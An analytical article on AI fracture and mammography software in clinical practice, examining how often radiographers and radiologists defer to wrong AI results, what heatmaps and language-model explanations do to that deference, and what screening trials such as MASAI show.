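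The trust's plans would save radiologists' time. In a second phase, orthopaedic doctors would treat patients with positive BoneView results without a radiologist's report. In a third, radiologists would stop reading some of the negative X-rays. The trust wants studies to support each step. It considers a missed fracture low-risk because of the next-day check, which the third phase would remove for those patients. Radiologists told Severinsen and colleagues that BoneView made too many mistakes to work alone.

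### New duties without new training or pay

The trust did not consult radiographers before it introduced the software, even though they were to be its main users. Radiologists took part from the start, attending meetings with suppliers, helping to plan the new pathway and testing the software. The trust held a workshop at each hospital for everyone involved in treating fractures, but only after it had chosen the product.

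Many radiographers welcomed their larger role, which now included assessing images, deciding where patients should go and advising on what to do next. At first they were more optimistic than the radiologists, though some also found the role stressful. They wanted training and pay to match it, and said they had taken on these tasks without extra training. The Society of Radiographers argues that a similar role is safe in Britain, but bases that argument on regular training, audit and feedback.

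The work also took longer. A radiographer may take up to 60 X-rays in a shift, and each analysis lasts a few minutes. With 60 X-rays, waiting for every result would take two hours at two minutes each, or five hours at five minutes each. Radiographers can do other things in the meantime, but the patient can't leave until the result arrives.

Staff thought the software helped inexperienced radiographers and radiologists most. They also worried that people would rely on it too much and trust their own judgement less. Radiologists feared that new colleagues would get too little practice with routine X-rays.

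### How often radiographers overrode the software

Kjetil Gundro Brurberg and colleagues at Vestre Viken studied what radiographers did with BoneView's results at Bærum Hospital in January 2024, a few months after its introduction. They published the study in the *European Journal of Radiology* in March 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* gives the main figures. Among 1,052 emergency examinations, BoneView had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Radiographers overrode its result in 204 cases (19%).

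| | BoneView was wrong | BoneView was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer overrode the result | 28 | 176 | 204 |
| Radiographer accepted the result | 57 | 789 | 846 |
| Total | 85 | 965 | 1,050 |

These counts leave out two of the 1,052 examinations. The article also lists 24 missed findings and 77 false ones, which add up to 101 errors, not 85. The most likely explanation is that some X-rays had more than one false mark. If all 77 false findings came from 61 examinations, the total would be 85 and the specificity would be about 90%, as reported.

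Radiographers were more likely to override BoneView when it was wrong (33%) than when it was right (18%), a difference too large to put down to chance. But they still accepted 57 of the 85 wrong results (67%).

Of the radiographers' 204 overrides, 176 (86%) went against a correct result. They overrode a larger share of BoneView's wrong results (33% of 85) than of its correct ones (18% of 965), but there were far more correct results to override. AuntMinnieEurope writes that BoneView was "more likely to be incorrect" when radiographers overrode it. That is true only in comparison with the results they accepted. BoneView was wrong in 14% of the cases they overrode and 7% of those they accepted.

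Accepting a wrong result didn't always put the patient at risk. BoneView had labelled 57% of its false positives "doubtful", and the pathway sends doubtful cases to a radiologist. A radiographer who accepted one of these was following the rules, and the patient lost some time. Misses matter more than false positives. If 55% of the results at Bærum were negative, as they were across the trust that month, about one in 24 negative results there was wrong. The researchers thought that only one of the 24 misses, a finger fracture that needed treatment, might have delayed a patient's care.

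Half of the misses were on X-rays of the knee and lower leg, which made up only 12% of the examinations. BoneView therefore missed something in about one in ten of these examinations, compared with about one in 77 of the others. A hospital could respond with a rule, such as having a doctor see every patient with an injured knee, instead of relying on radiographers to notice each miss.

### Did radiographers do better than the software alone?

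Brurberg and colleagues conclude that they did. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table if the task is to read the X-ray correctly. BoneView alone was right in 965 of 1,050 cases (92%). If every override had reversed BoneView's reading, radiographers and software together would have been right in 817 (78%).

A radiographer at Bærum decides where the patient should go, and even a correct reading of the X-ray may not lead to the best decision. For example, BoneView might find no fracture on the wrist X-ray of a woman who fell on her outstretched hand, and the radiologist might agree the next day. BoneView's result would be correct, but if her doctor suspected a scaphoid fracture, sending her home would still be a mistake because that fracture may not be visible yet.

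Another Norwegian hospital has written down many such exceptions. Under Sykehuset i Vestfold's *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens* (2026), radiographers must not send a patient home on a negative result if the X-ray is to check for a scaphoid fracture, a thumb injury, a torn finger tendon or a broken elbow in a child. They must also keep any patient who they themselves suspect has a fracture or think needs a doctor. If BoneView finds only a bone lesion, or only fluid in a joint other than the knee or elbow, the patient goes home despite the positive finding, and the family doctor gets the result.

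If Bærum's radiographers were making similar decisions, many of the 176 overrides could have been good ones. Radiographers and software differed only in the 204 cases with an override, so the radiographers did better if they were right in more than half of these, or at least 103. If all 28 overrides of wrong results were right, another 75 of the 176, or 43%, would also have to be right to support the researchers' conclusion.

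That seems achievable, but AuntMinnieEurope gives no breakdown of the 176 that would confirm or rule it out, and it reports sensitivity and specificity only for the software. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although keeping a healthy person for an extra hour does less harm than sending home someone with a fracture. The study covers one month at one hospital, and its lead author works for the trust that designed the pathway.

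If the conclusion is right, the radiographers' advantage came mostly from knowing things that were not in the image, and much less from catching BoneView's errors. Some of that advantage doesn't depend on individual judgement, since a hospital can turn the scaphoid exception into a rule. It is harder to write a rule for spotting misread X-rays, and the radiographers caught a third of BoneView's errors.

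Vestfold tells its radiographers which errors to expect. BoneView can miss some obvious fractures, as well as fractures next to an artificial joint. It can also mistake an old fracture for a new one, a child's growth plate for a fracture, or an artificial hip for a dislocation. The procedure requires radiographers to check both the images and the result thoroughly before the patient moves on. If BoneView can't analyse one of the images, a negative result covers only the others, and the radiographer has to examine all the images carefully.

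In Vestre Viken's own test, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93% to 98% when they used BoneView, according to AuntMinnie. This gives some support to the idea that people and software can do better together, but the figures don't cover radiographers.

### Similar pathways in other hospitals

The Vestre Viken model has spread, but how much the radiographer decides varies. At Tergooi, a Dutch hospital, radiographers can also reassure patients and send them home if BoneView finds nothing in an injured arm or leg. In ICT&health's *AI BoneView helpt Tergooi bij analyse röntgenbeelden*, a Tergooi radiologist says that final responsibility stays with the radiologists, who check the images afterwards.

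Between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., Vestfold sends patients with doubtful results, marked by a dotted box, to the injury clinic, apart from a few exceptions such as a doubtful bone lesion. Overnight, it sends them home. The hospital gives doubtful X-rays priority for reporting, and a nurse calls the patient if the report shows an injury that BoneView missed.

Radiographers have less to decide in Bergen, where they take a mobile X-ray machine to nursing homes and pass BoneView's result to the home's doctor, who decides what to do. Helse Bergen's *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste* (2026) makes the radiographer responsible for passing on the result and a doctor in the radiology department responsible for the report, which often follows the same day but can take a few days. The department planned to start work in August 2026 on a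 further step in which a hospital doctor would decide how to treat simple injuries and the radiographer would carry out the treatment on the spot.

### The English and Danish approaches

In England, the software is meant to help the person already treating the patient. In January 2025, NICE conditionally allowed urgent care staff in the NHS to use four fracture tools, including BoneView, while more evidence is collected on how they perform in practice.

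An urgent care nurse who sees the result has examined the patient and knows where it hurts, while a Norwegian radiographer may know that only from the referral or from talking to the patient. But the nurse may look at far fewer X-rays than a radiographer does and could find it harder to tell when the software's mark is wrong.

An Italian hospital has tried something close to the English arrangement. Its orthopaedic doctors began using BoneView in February 2025 on night shifts without a radiologist in the building. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* compared how often the hospital called patients back before and after the change. The hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) before and 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recalls for missed fractures went from 16 to 13.

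BoneView may have made no difference there, or the study may have been too small to detect its effect. Recalls are so rare that a study would need well over 100,000 patients in each period to show a fall of that size reliably. Before-and-after figures can also shift for other reasons, such as a change of staff. A randomised trial in Oxford could separate the software's effect from such changes when it reports results.

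Danish hospitals checked emergency department X-rays the next day even before they had the software. A radiologist or reporting radiographer reviews the images with an orthopaedic surgeon at a daily meeting called the injury conference, and the hospital contacts patients whose first diagnosis was wrong. Lillebaelt Hospital added a fracture tool to this process for the staff who interpret X-rays in its two emergency departments.

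*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* surveyed these staff in the summer of 2025 and received 56 responses. Of the respondents, 51 found the tool easy enough to use, 48 were satisfied with it as a decision aid, and 38 agreed that it detected fractures reliably. Their confidence in their own assessment also depended on the tool's result.

Danish reporting radiographers have more authority over the software than radiographers at Vestre Viken. *AI in diagnostic radiology* (2026) compared two versions of a fracture tool on X-rays of hands and ankles, and used the reporting radiographers' reports as the correct answer. At Vestre Viken, the radiologist's report is the check on both the radiographer and the software.

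The Lillebaelt survey measured what staff think of the tool, but people can be satisfied with software whose mistakes they don't notice. Because the software is usually right, it is hard to tell in ordinary practice whether a reader checked a result or merely accepted it. Experiments can test this by giving radiographers and doctors wrong results on purpose.

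## Do readers notice when the software is wrong?

Readers often don't notice when the software is wrong. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers knew the right answer for every image and deliberately made the software's result wrong on many of them. How often readers accepted a wrong result depended on the reader and the kind of mistake.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

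In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

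When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

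Beginners were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested a more suspicious category than the true one. In these cases they scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Following such a suggestion would mean worry and unnecessary tests for the patient rather than a missed cancer.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so nobody knows how they would have done on those 12 unaided, and some of the 12 may have been harder than the rest. A wrong category also doesn't always change a woman's care, because the lowest two categories both lead to routine screening. The 19.8% figure therefore isn't the share of cancers that beginners caught. The results still show that a plausible suggestion can lead even a very experienced radiologist away from the right answer.

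### Missed cancers and false alarms

The researchers had decided which suggestions would be wrong, and a real product may make different mistakes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial tool from Lunit and mammograms on which it had made real errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the tool's marks on the screen. Taib and colleagues had chosen 14 cancers that the tool missed, 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked, and 32 mammograms that it read correctly.

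When the readers used the tool, their median sensitivity on the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without the tool but only five or six with it. On the normal mammograms that the tool falsely marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly cleared five or six of the 14 women instead of three.

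Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that false marks pose comparatively little risk to a radiologist's judgement, but the experiment gives only limited support for that. Readers called back fewer women in both sets of cases when they used the tool. They could have become more reluctant to call anyone back, which would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women whatever the tool showed. But callbacks fell by 32 percentage points for the cancers the tool missed and by 18 for the other cases, which suggests that the absence of a mark had an effect of its own.

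The false marks may also have had low scores. The tool scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and displayed a mark on every region that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers judged a region on it suspicious enough to call the woman back when they read it without the tool, but only two did with the tool. A low score beside a worrying area may reassure readers, but they might well accept a false mark with a score of 90.

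Readers also spent time dealing with the marks. The median reading lasted 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

### What eye-tracking adds

Taib and colleagues also recorded where the readers looked. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers fixated (paused their eyes on one spot) 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they read the same images unaided. On normal mammograms with false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 unaided. When the tool was right, the readers' gaze didn't change.

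These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Over a 30-second reading, 0.44 fixations per second comes to about 13 fixations, and 0.47 to about 14. The researchers take the change as a sign that readers searched less when the tool had marked nothing, and so overlooked cancers. But one fewer fixation in half a minute seems too small a change to explain why readers found only about half as many of these cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. Fixation rates for the whole image don't show whether a reader looked at the cancer.

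*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking experiment with a different product, found a similar shift in attention. Radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, time spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, while the share of the breast they covered fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. They became slightly more accurate overall, and the researchers describe the search as more efficient. That efficiency depends on the tool marking the right place, because readers spend less time on the rest of the breast, where a cancer it missed would be.

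### Second readers after a software first reading

In many European breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed a radiologist with second readers who followed AI software.

| First reader | Measure | After the first reading | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
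| Radiologist | Sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Radiologist | Specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Software | Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Software | Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |

Radiologists and software missed almost the same share of cancers on the first reading. Second readers then raised sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points when a radiologist had read first, but by only 1.6 when the software had. They were much better at removing the software's false alarms, raising specificity by eight points. In the eye-tracking experiment, too, people corrected some of the software's false alarms but recovered few of the cancers it missed.

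The software may have missed cancers that are also harder for people to see, which would explain part of the gap. The figures are also net changes, so a second reader who found two missed cancers and wrongly cleared two others would appear to have had no effect.

### Radiographers and students

Most of these experiments tested radiologists, but in Vestre Viken a radiographer checks the result before a patient goes home. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant received three examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first judged the images without AI, then saw a heatmap from a tool the researchers had trained, and finally saw the tool's classification ("pathology" or "no pathology") with a confidence percentage.

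The tool was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It had done well on its original test images but badly on these, which came from a hospital in Australia. In one case it labelled an X-ray showing pathology as normal, with 99.3% confidence.

| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the tool was right | Rose from 44.3% to 57.3% | Rose from 50.5% to 65.2% |
| Accuracy when the tool was wrong | Fell from 59.0% to 49.4% | Fell from 68.6% to 64.3% |
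| Said the verdict had changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |

Qualified radiographers' accuracy rose about as much as students' after correct verdicts from the software and fell less than half as much after wrong ones. The clearest difference between the groups was how readily they changed their minds, and this difference was statistically significant. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, and the drops after wrong verdicts are based on very few decisions. Qualified radiographers made only 39 such decisions, so their fall of 4.3 points amounts to about two answers.

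Before getting any help, both groups were more accurate on the X-rays that the tool got wrong than on those it got right, so the tool's errors weren't limited to X-rays that people also find difficult. Some participants gave up a correct answer on X-rays that they could read better than the tool.

On X-rays that showed pathology, average accuracy across both groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after readers saw the heatmap alone, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the verdict. Students, however, finished slightly less accurate than they had started.

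The experiment's conditions differed greatly from those of a radiology department. Around 43% of the participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. They gave their first answers image by image but responded to the software's verdict after seeing the whole examination, so some of the improvement may come from having seen every view. Rainey and colleagues collected their data in 2021. The tool they tested was wrong 43% of the time, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. The experiment is still useful because few others have tested radiographers.

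### How far experience protects

Experience helped in every experiment that compared groups, but by very different amounts. It protected best against false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Nine readers rated the same 20 cases with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

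Even a few years of training may make readers less likely to be misled by AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written breast cases with simulated AI risk estimates. The more advanced trainees had about a tenth the odds of being misled compared with the less advanced ones. The researchers want larger studies at several institutions to confirm this result.

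Very experienced readers were not misled at all by false aneurysm marks, but the NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, found far fewer cancers when the tool missed them. This may be because a false mark shows an expert where to look, and the expert can recognise a harmless structure there. When the tool marks nothing, the expert has to search the whole image to find the mistake, and knowledge may do less to keep them searching than to help them judge a marked spot.

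### Do heatmaps help readers catch errors?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether a box or heatmap helps readers notice the software's mistakes. In theory, the marking lets the reader check the software. If the software reports a fracture but highlights a shadow beside the bone, the reader has grounds to reject the result.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 study of 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, who each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The tool explained its advice either locally, by drawing a box around the suspicious area, or globally, by showing similar X-rays from earlier patients.

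When the tool's advice was correct, the doctors were right 92.8% of the time if it was explained with a box and 85.3% if it was explained with similar cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, so they got about three in four answers wrong with either explanation. Compared with similar cases, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, which makes them the better choice if the tool is usually right. Boxes also led the doctors to agree with the tool faster, whether or not it was right.

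Heatmaps did much better in a 2026 study of mammograms. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with the same advice plus heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale similar to BI-RADS, without telling the radiologists.

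AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the AI's advice before reading the mammogram followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations, or 17.8% with heatmaps. Reading the mammogram first helped little, as radiologists still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of altered cases, or 17.2% with heatmaps.

Two features of the design probably make the heatmaps look more useful than they are. The radiologists always saw them in the third round, after reading every mammogram twice. The researchers also altered the AI's recommendation but not the AI itself. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, as the description suggests, they would have shown the areas behind its original recommendation and might have clashed with the altered one, which would be a sign to radiologists that something was wrong. When a real tool makes a mistake,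 its heatmap highlights whatever led to the mistake, so radiologists don't get that sign.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems. The study randomly assigned 113 American radiologists to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heatmap. Every radiologist looked for lung lesions on the same 50 chest X-rays, and the errors in the scores were ones the AI had actually made.

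| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI results followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Heatmaps made the radiologists more accurate overall by leading them to reject fewer of the AI's correct results. The heatmaps didn't help them catch its errors. If anything, the radiologists caught slightly fewer, but the AI was wrong on only five images, so the difference was about a third of an X-ray per person.

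The accuracy figures imply that the AI's five errors were two missed lesions, out of seven, and three false alarms among the 43 X-rays without a lesion. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, or 6.3 of the seven on average, so they must have found at least two-thirds of the ones the AI missed. They did worse on the false alarms. The group with heatmaps must have accepted at least 60% of them, and the group with scores alone nearly half or more.

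This reverses the pattern in the mammography experiments, where readers handled false alarms better than misses. The radiologists looking for lung lesions often reported one where there was none, even against the AI's correct advice. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A reader who already tends to report lesions will catch many of the software's misses but also accept many of its false alarms, so which kind of software error does most harm depends partly on the reader's existing tendency.

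Senoner and colleagues ran the same experiment with factory workers who checked circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps raised the share of wrong AI results that the workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. A worker can usually see whether a component is missing from the highlighted part of a board, but a radiologist may still be unsure what a highlighted shadow on a lung is, and the highlighting may persuade them to accept the software's assessment. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees that a heatmap shows which area the software relied on but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

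A box around a displaced wrist fracture should be easier to check than a heatmap over a faint lung nodule. Neither helps much when the software misses an abnormality, because it leaves the abnormality unmarked. In the lung experiment, radiologists with heatmaps found exactly the same share of lesions as those without.

### Persuasive text from language models

A language model can produce explanations for its answers in fluent medical prose. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers judged 100 chest cases (X-rays and other scans) with help from OpenAI's models. One model received radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while an older model that received the images themselves was right in only 27%.

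The researchers rated the quality of the models' explanations. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but also raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, a woman had a rare tumour of the lung's lining. The model named a different tumour and supported its answer with a detailed description of the scan. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis, but all five were right after reading the model's explanation.

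Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. Readers also made better decisions when the model's confidence was high, so they might reasonably use confidence as a guide, though this could fail with another model. The Decoder reports that on Radiology's Last Exam, models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

The way a model presents its answer matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without help from GPT-4. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz and used CT or MRI scans. Radiologists who had help saw one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses,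 or a step-by-step account of how the model had reached its answer.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help. The plain diagnosis and the ranked list brought no statistically significant gain. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in roughly 25% to 31% of cases with the plain diagnosis and 30% with the step-by-step account. With the ranked list, they gave the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

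The result for the list is surprising, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. A list may make radiologists think the model has already considered the alternatives, so they feel less need to do so themselves. But the model was wrong on different cases in each format, and radiologists may have made the same mistake on some of those cases without its help. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the advantage of the step-by-step account was no longer significant.

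Both experiments used models that are no longer the best available. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but their explanations may also make the remaining mistakes more convincing.

None of these experiments tested radiologists editing draft reports of plain X-rays, although many departments now use language models to write such drafts. A radiologist editing a draft does not have to accept or reject each statement separately.

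### How far the results carry over to hospitals

The software is wrong much less often in a hospital than in these experiments. It was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the cases in Taib and colleagues' and 43% of the examinations in Rainey and colleagues'. At Bærum Hospital, BoneView was wrong in about 8% of cases. People who see many errors tend to become suspicious. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, trust in the tool fell after three examinations from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students, and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. A radiographer who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row has less reason to be suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily people accept an error in daily work.

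The test sets also contain far more disease than ordinary practice, which affects readers even without software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a Swedish experiment in which about half of the mammograms showed cancer. Unaided radiologists expected cancer and reported it freely, so their sensitivity was much higher and their specificity much lower than in the original screening assessments of the same women. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%.

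The same thing may have happened in the eye-tracking experiment. Without the tool, the typical reader called back 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the tool later marked. Readers this ready to call women back will also catch some cancers they would miss in ordinary screening, so the starting figure of 71% is probably too high for normal practice, and the fall to 39% may be too large.

The problem could be worse in real screening for another reason, which is that fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) describes an editorial in which Wolfe argues that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. Some of these effects would make the fall larger and others would make it smaller, and the experiments alone cannot show its true size. Sánchez (2026), in the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly treats the harm from reliance on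 AI as a signal from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

In the experiments by Taib, Senoner and Rainey, readers followed many of the real errors of commercial or trained models, so deference is not just a product of simulated advice. But researchers who simulate a tool and choose its errors themselves may make them too easy or too hard to spot. The large benefit of heatmaps in the Milan study may well depend on how the researchers created the errors.

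The Milan study had two radiologists at each level of experience and the aneurysm study had three, too few to establish how much experience protects readers from the software's errors. But the finding that beginners are more easily misled is fairly secure, because it recurred in several studies, across different countries and kinds of image. The idea that experts can safely dismiss false alarms is not well supported, since it rests mainly on ten screening readers and three aneurysm readers, and the 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions accepted many false alarms.

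No patient could come to harm in any of these experiments, so participants might have taken less care than they would at work, especially those reading X-rays on a phone. They might also have taken more, because they knew that researchers were checking their answers. People evidently defer to wrong results at work too. In the closest comparison from a hospital, at Bærum, radiographers seeing real patients accepted two-thirds of BoneView's wrong results, although many of those patients then went to a radiologist anyway.

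The number of patients affected depends on how often the software is wrong and how often readers defer to it. The fracture tool from the earlier example misses 10 of the 200 fractures among 1,000 injured patients. If its readers behaved like the mammogram readers, which is unproven and probably pessimistic, they would find about seven of those ten fractures on their own but only about four with the tool. Deference would then lead to three more missed fractures in every 1,000 patients. The tool would reduce missed fractures overall only if, among the 190 it marks correctly, it drew readers' attention to more than three that they would otherwise have missed.

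## Does reading with the software still find more disease overall?

In breast screening it does, according to the best evidence so far. On chest and bone X-rays the gains have been small or absent.

### The break-even point

The trade-off in the fracture example, between disease found because of a mark and disease lost to deference, applies to any tool. Suppose a tool marks a share *a* of the patients who have a disease. A reader using the tool finds a share *d1* of the marked cases and *d0* of the unmarked ones. Reader and tool together then have a sensitivity of:

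a·d1 + (1 − a)·d0

Working alone, the same reader would find *u1* of the first group and *u0* of the second, which gives a·u1 + (1 − a)·u0. The tool helps when the first sum is larger than the second, or:

a(d1 − u1) > (1 − a)(u0 − d0)

The left side is what the reader gains on marked cases, and the right side is what the reader loses on unmarked ones.

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the tool had missed. If a tool marks 90% of cancers, a drop of that size on the other 10% lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Readers must gain about 3.6 points on the marked cancers to make up for it (3.2 divided by 0.9). If the tool marks only 70%, they must gain about 13.7 points.

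| Share of disease the tool marks | Gain needed on marked cases to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 77.8% | 9.1 points |
| 70% | 13.7 points |
| 54.1% | 27.1 points |
| 20.8% | 122 points (impossible) |

Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* that the sensitivity of seven commercial tools for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. The weakest tool missed 79.2% of the cancers, so no improvement in reading the ones it marked could offset a 32-point loss on the rest.

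The 54.1% sensitivity comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's mammography tool on 115,973 NHS mammograms. The first human reader's sensitivity was lower, at 43.7%. Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found after the screening.

These break-even points are only illustrations. The 32-point loss comes from ten readers and a small test in which the tool was wrong on nearly half of the mammograms. A smaller loss reduces the required gain in proportion, so a 10-point loss with a tool that is right 90% of the time would require a gain of only 1.1 points. The loss may also depend on the tool's quality, since readers might defer more to a tool they rarely see fail.

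On the marked cases, readers can gain only as much as they were missing without the tool. If they already find 98% of the cancers that a tool marks, they can gain at most two points there, which is too little to offset the 3.6. An equally sensitive tool that marks cancers readers tend to overlook could help much more.

### How rarely a reader meets a missed cancer

If 6 women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer and the tool finds 90% of these cancers, it would miss 0.6 per 1,000, or about one in every 1,700 screens. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see three of these missed cancers. In Taib and colleagues' test, 14 of the 60 mammograms, or nearly one in four, had a cancer that the tool missed.

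Radiologists who search the images the software left unmarked as carefully as they would without it will almost always find nothing. If they stop searching that carefully, no harm is visible for months, because a woman with an overlooked cancer goes home with the same normal result as a woman without cancer.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, and having software set aside the most clearly normal mammograms would do little to change that. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the mammograms raises the rate in the remaining half to only 0.8%. Cancer is also far rarer among the images a good tool leaves unmarked than among all the images together.

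The number of missed cancers also depends on how long researchers follow the women. The figures for Google's tool imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women over the 39 months, and the tool missed about eight of them. Many of the missed cancers were probably too small to see on the original mammogram or had not yet developed, so even a careful reader could not have found them all.

### What the screening trials found

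Missed cancers are rare, so researchers need very large trials to tell whether the software leads to more of them. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden, which assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results.

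In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
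|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers are the best test of whether readers had become careless, since they include those that both the software and the radiologist missed. In the AI group, only one radiologist read most women's images, often after the software had given them a low score. If deferring to the software had made radiologists miss many more cancers, the number of interval cancers should have gone up, but it did not.

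The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers set a 20% increase as the most they would accept, so the result narrowly met their standard. Lund University nevertheless claimed "fewer missed cancer cases" in the title of *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

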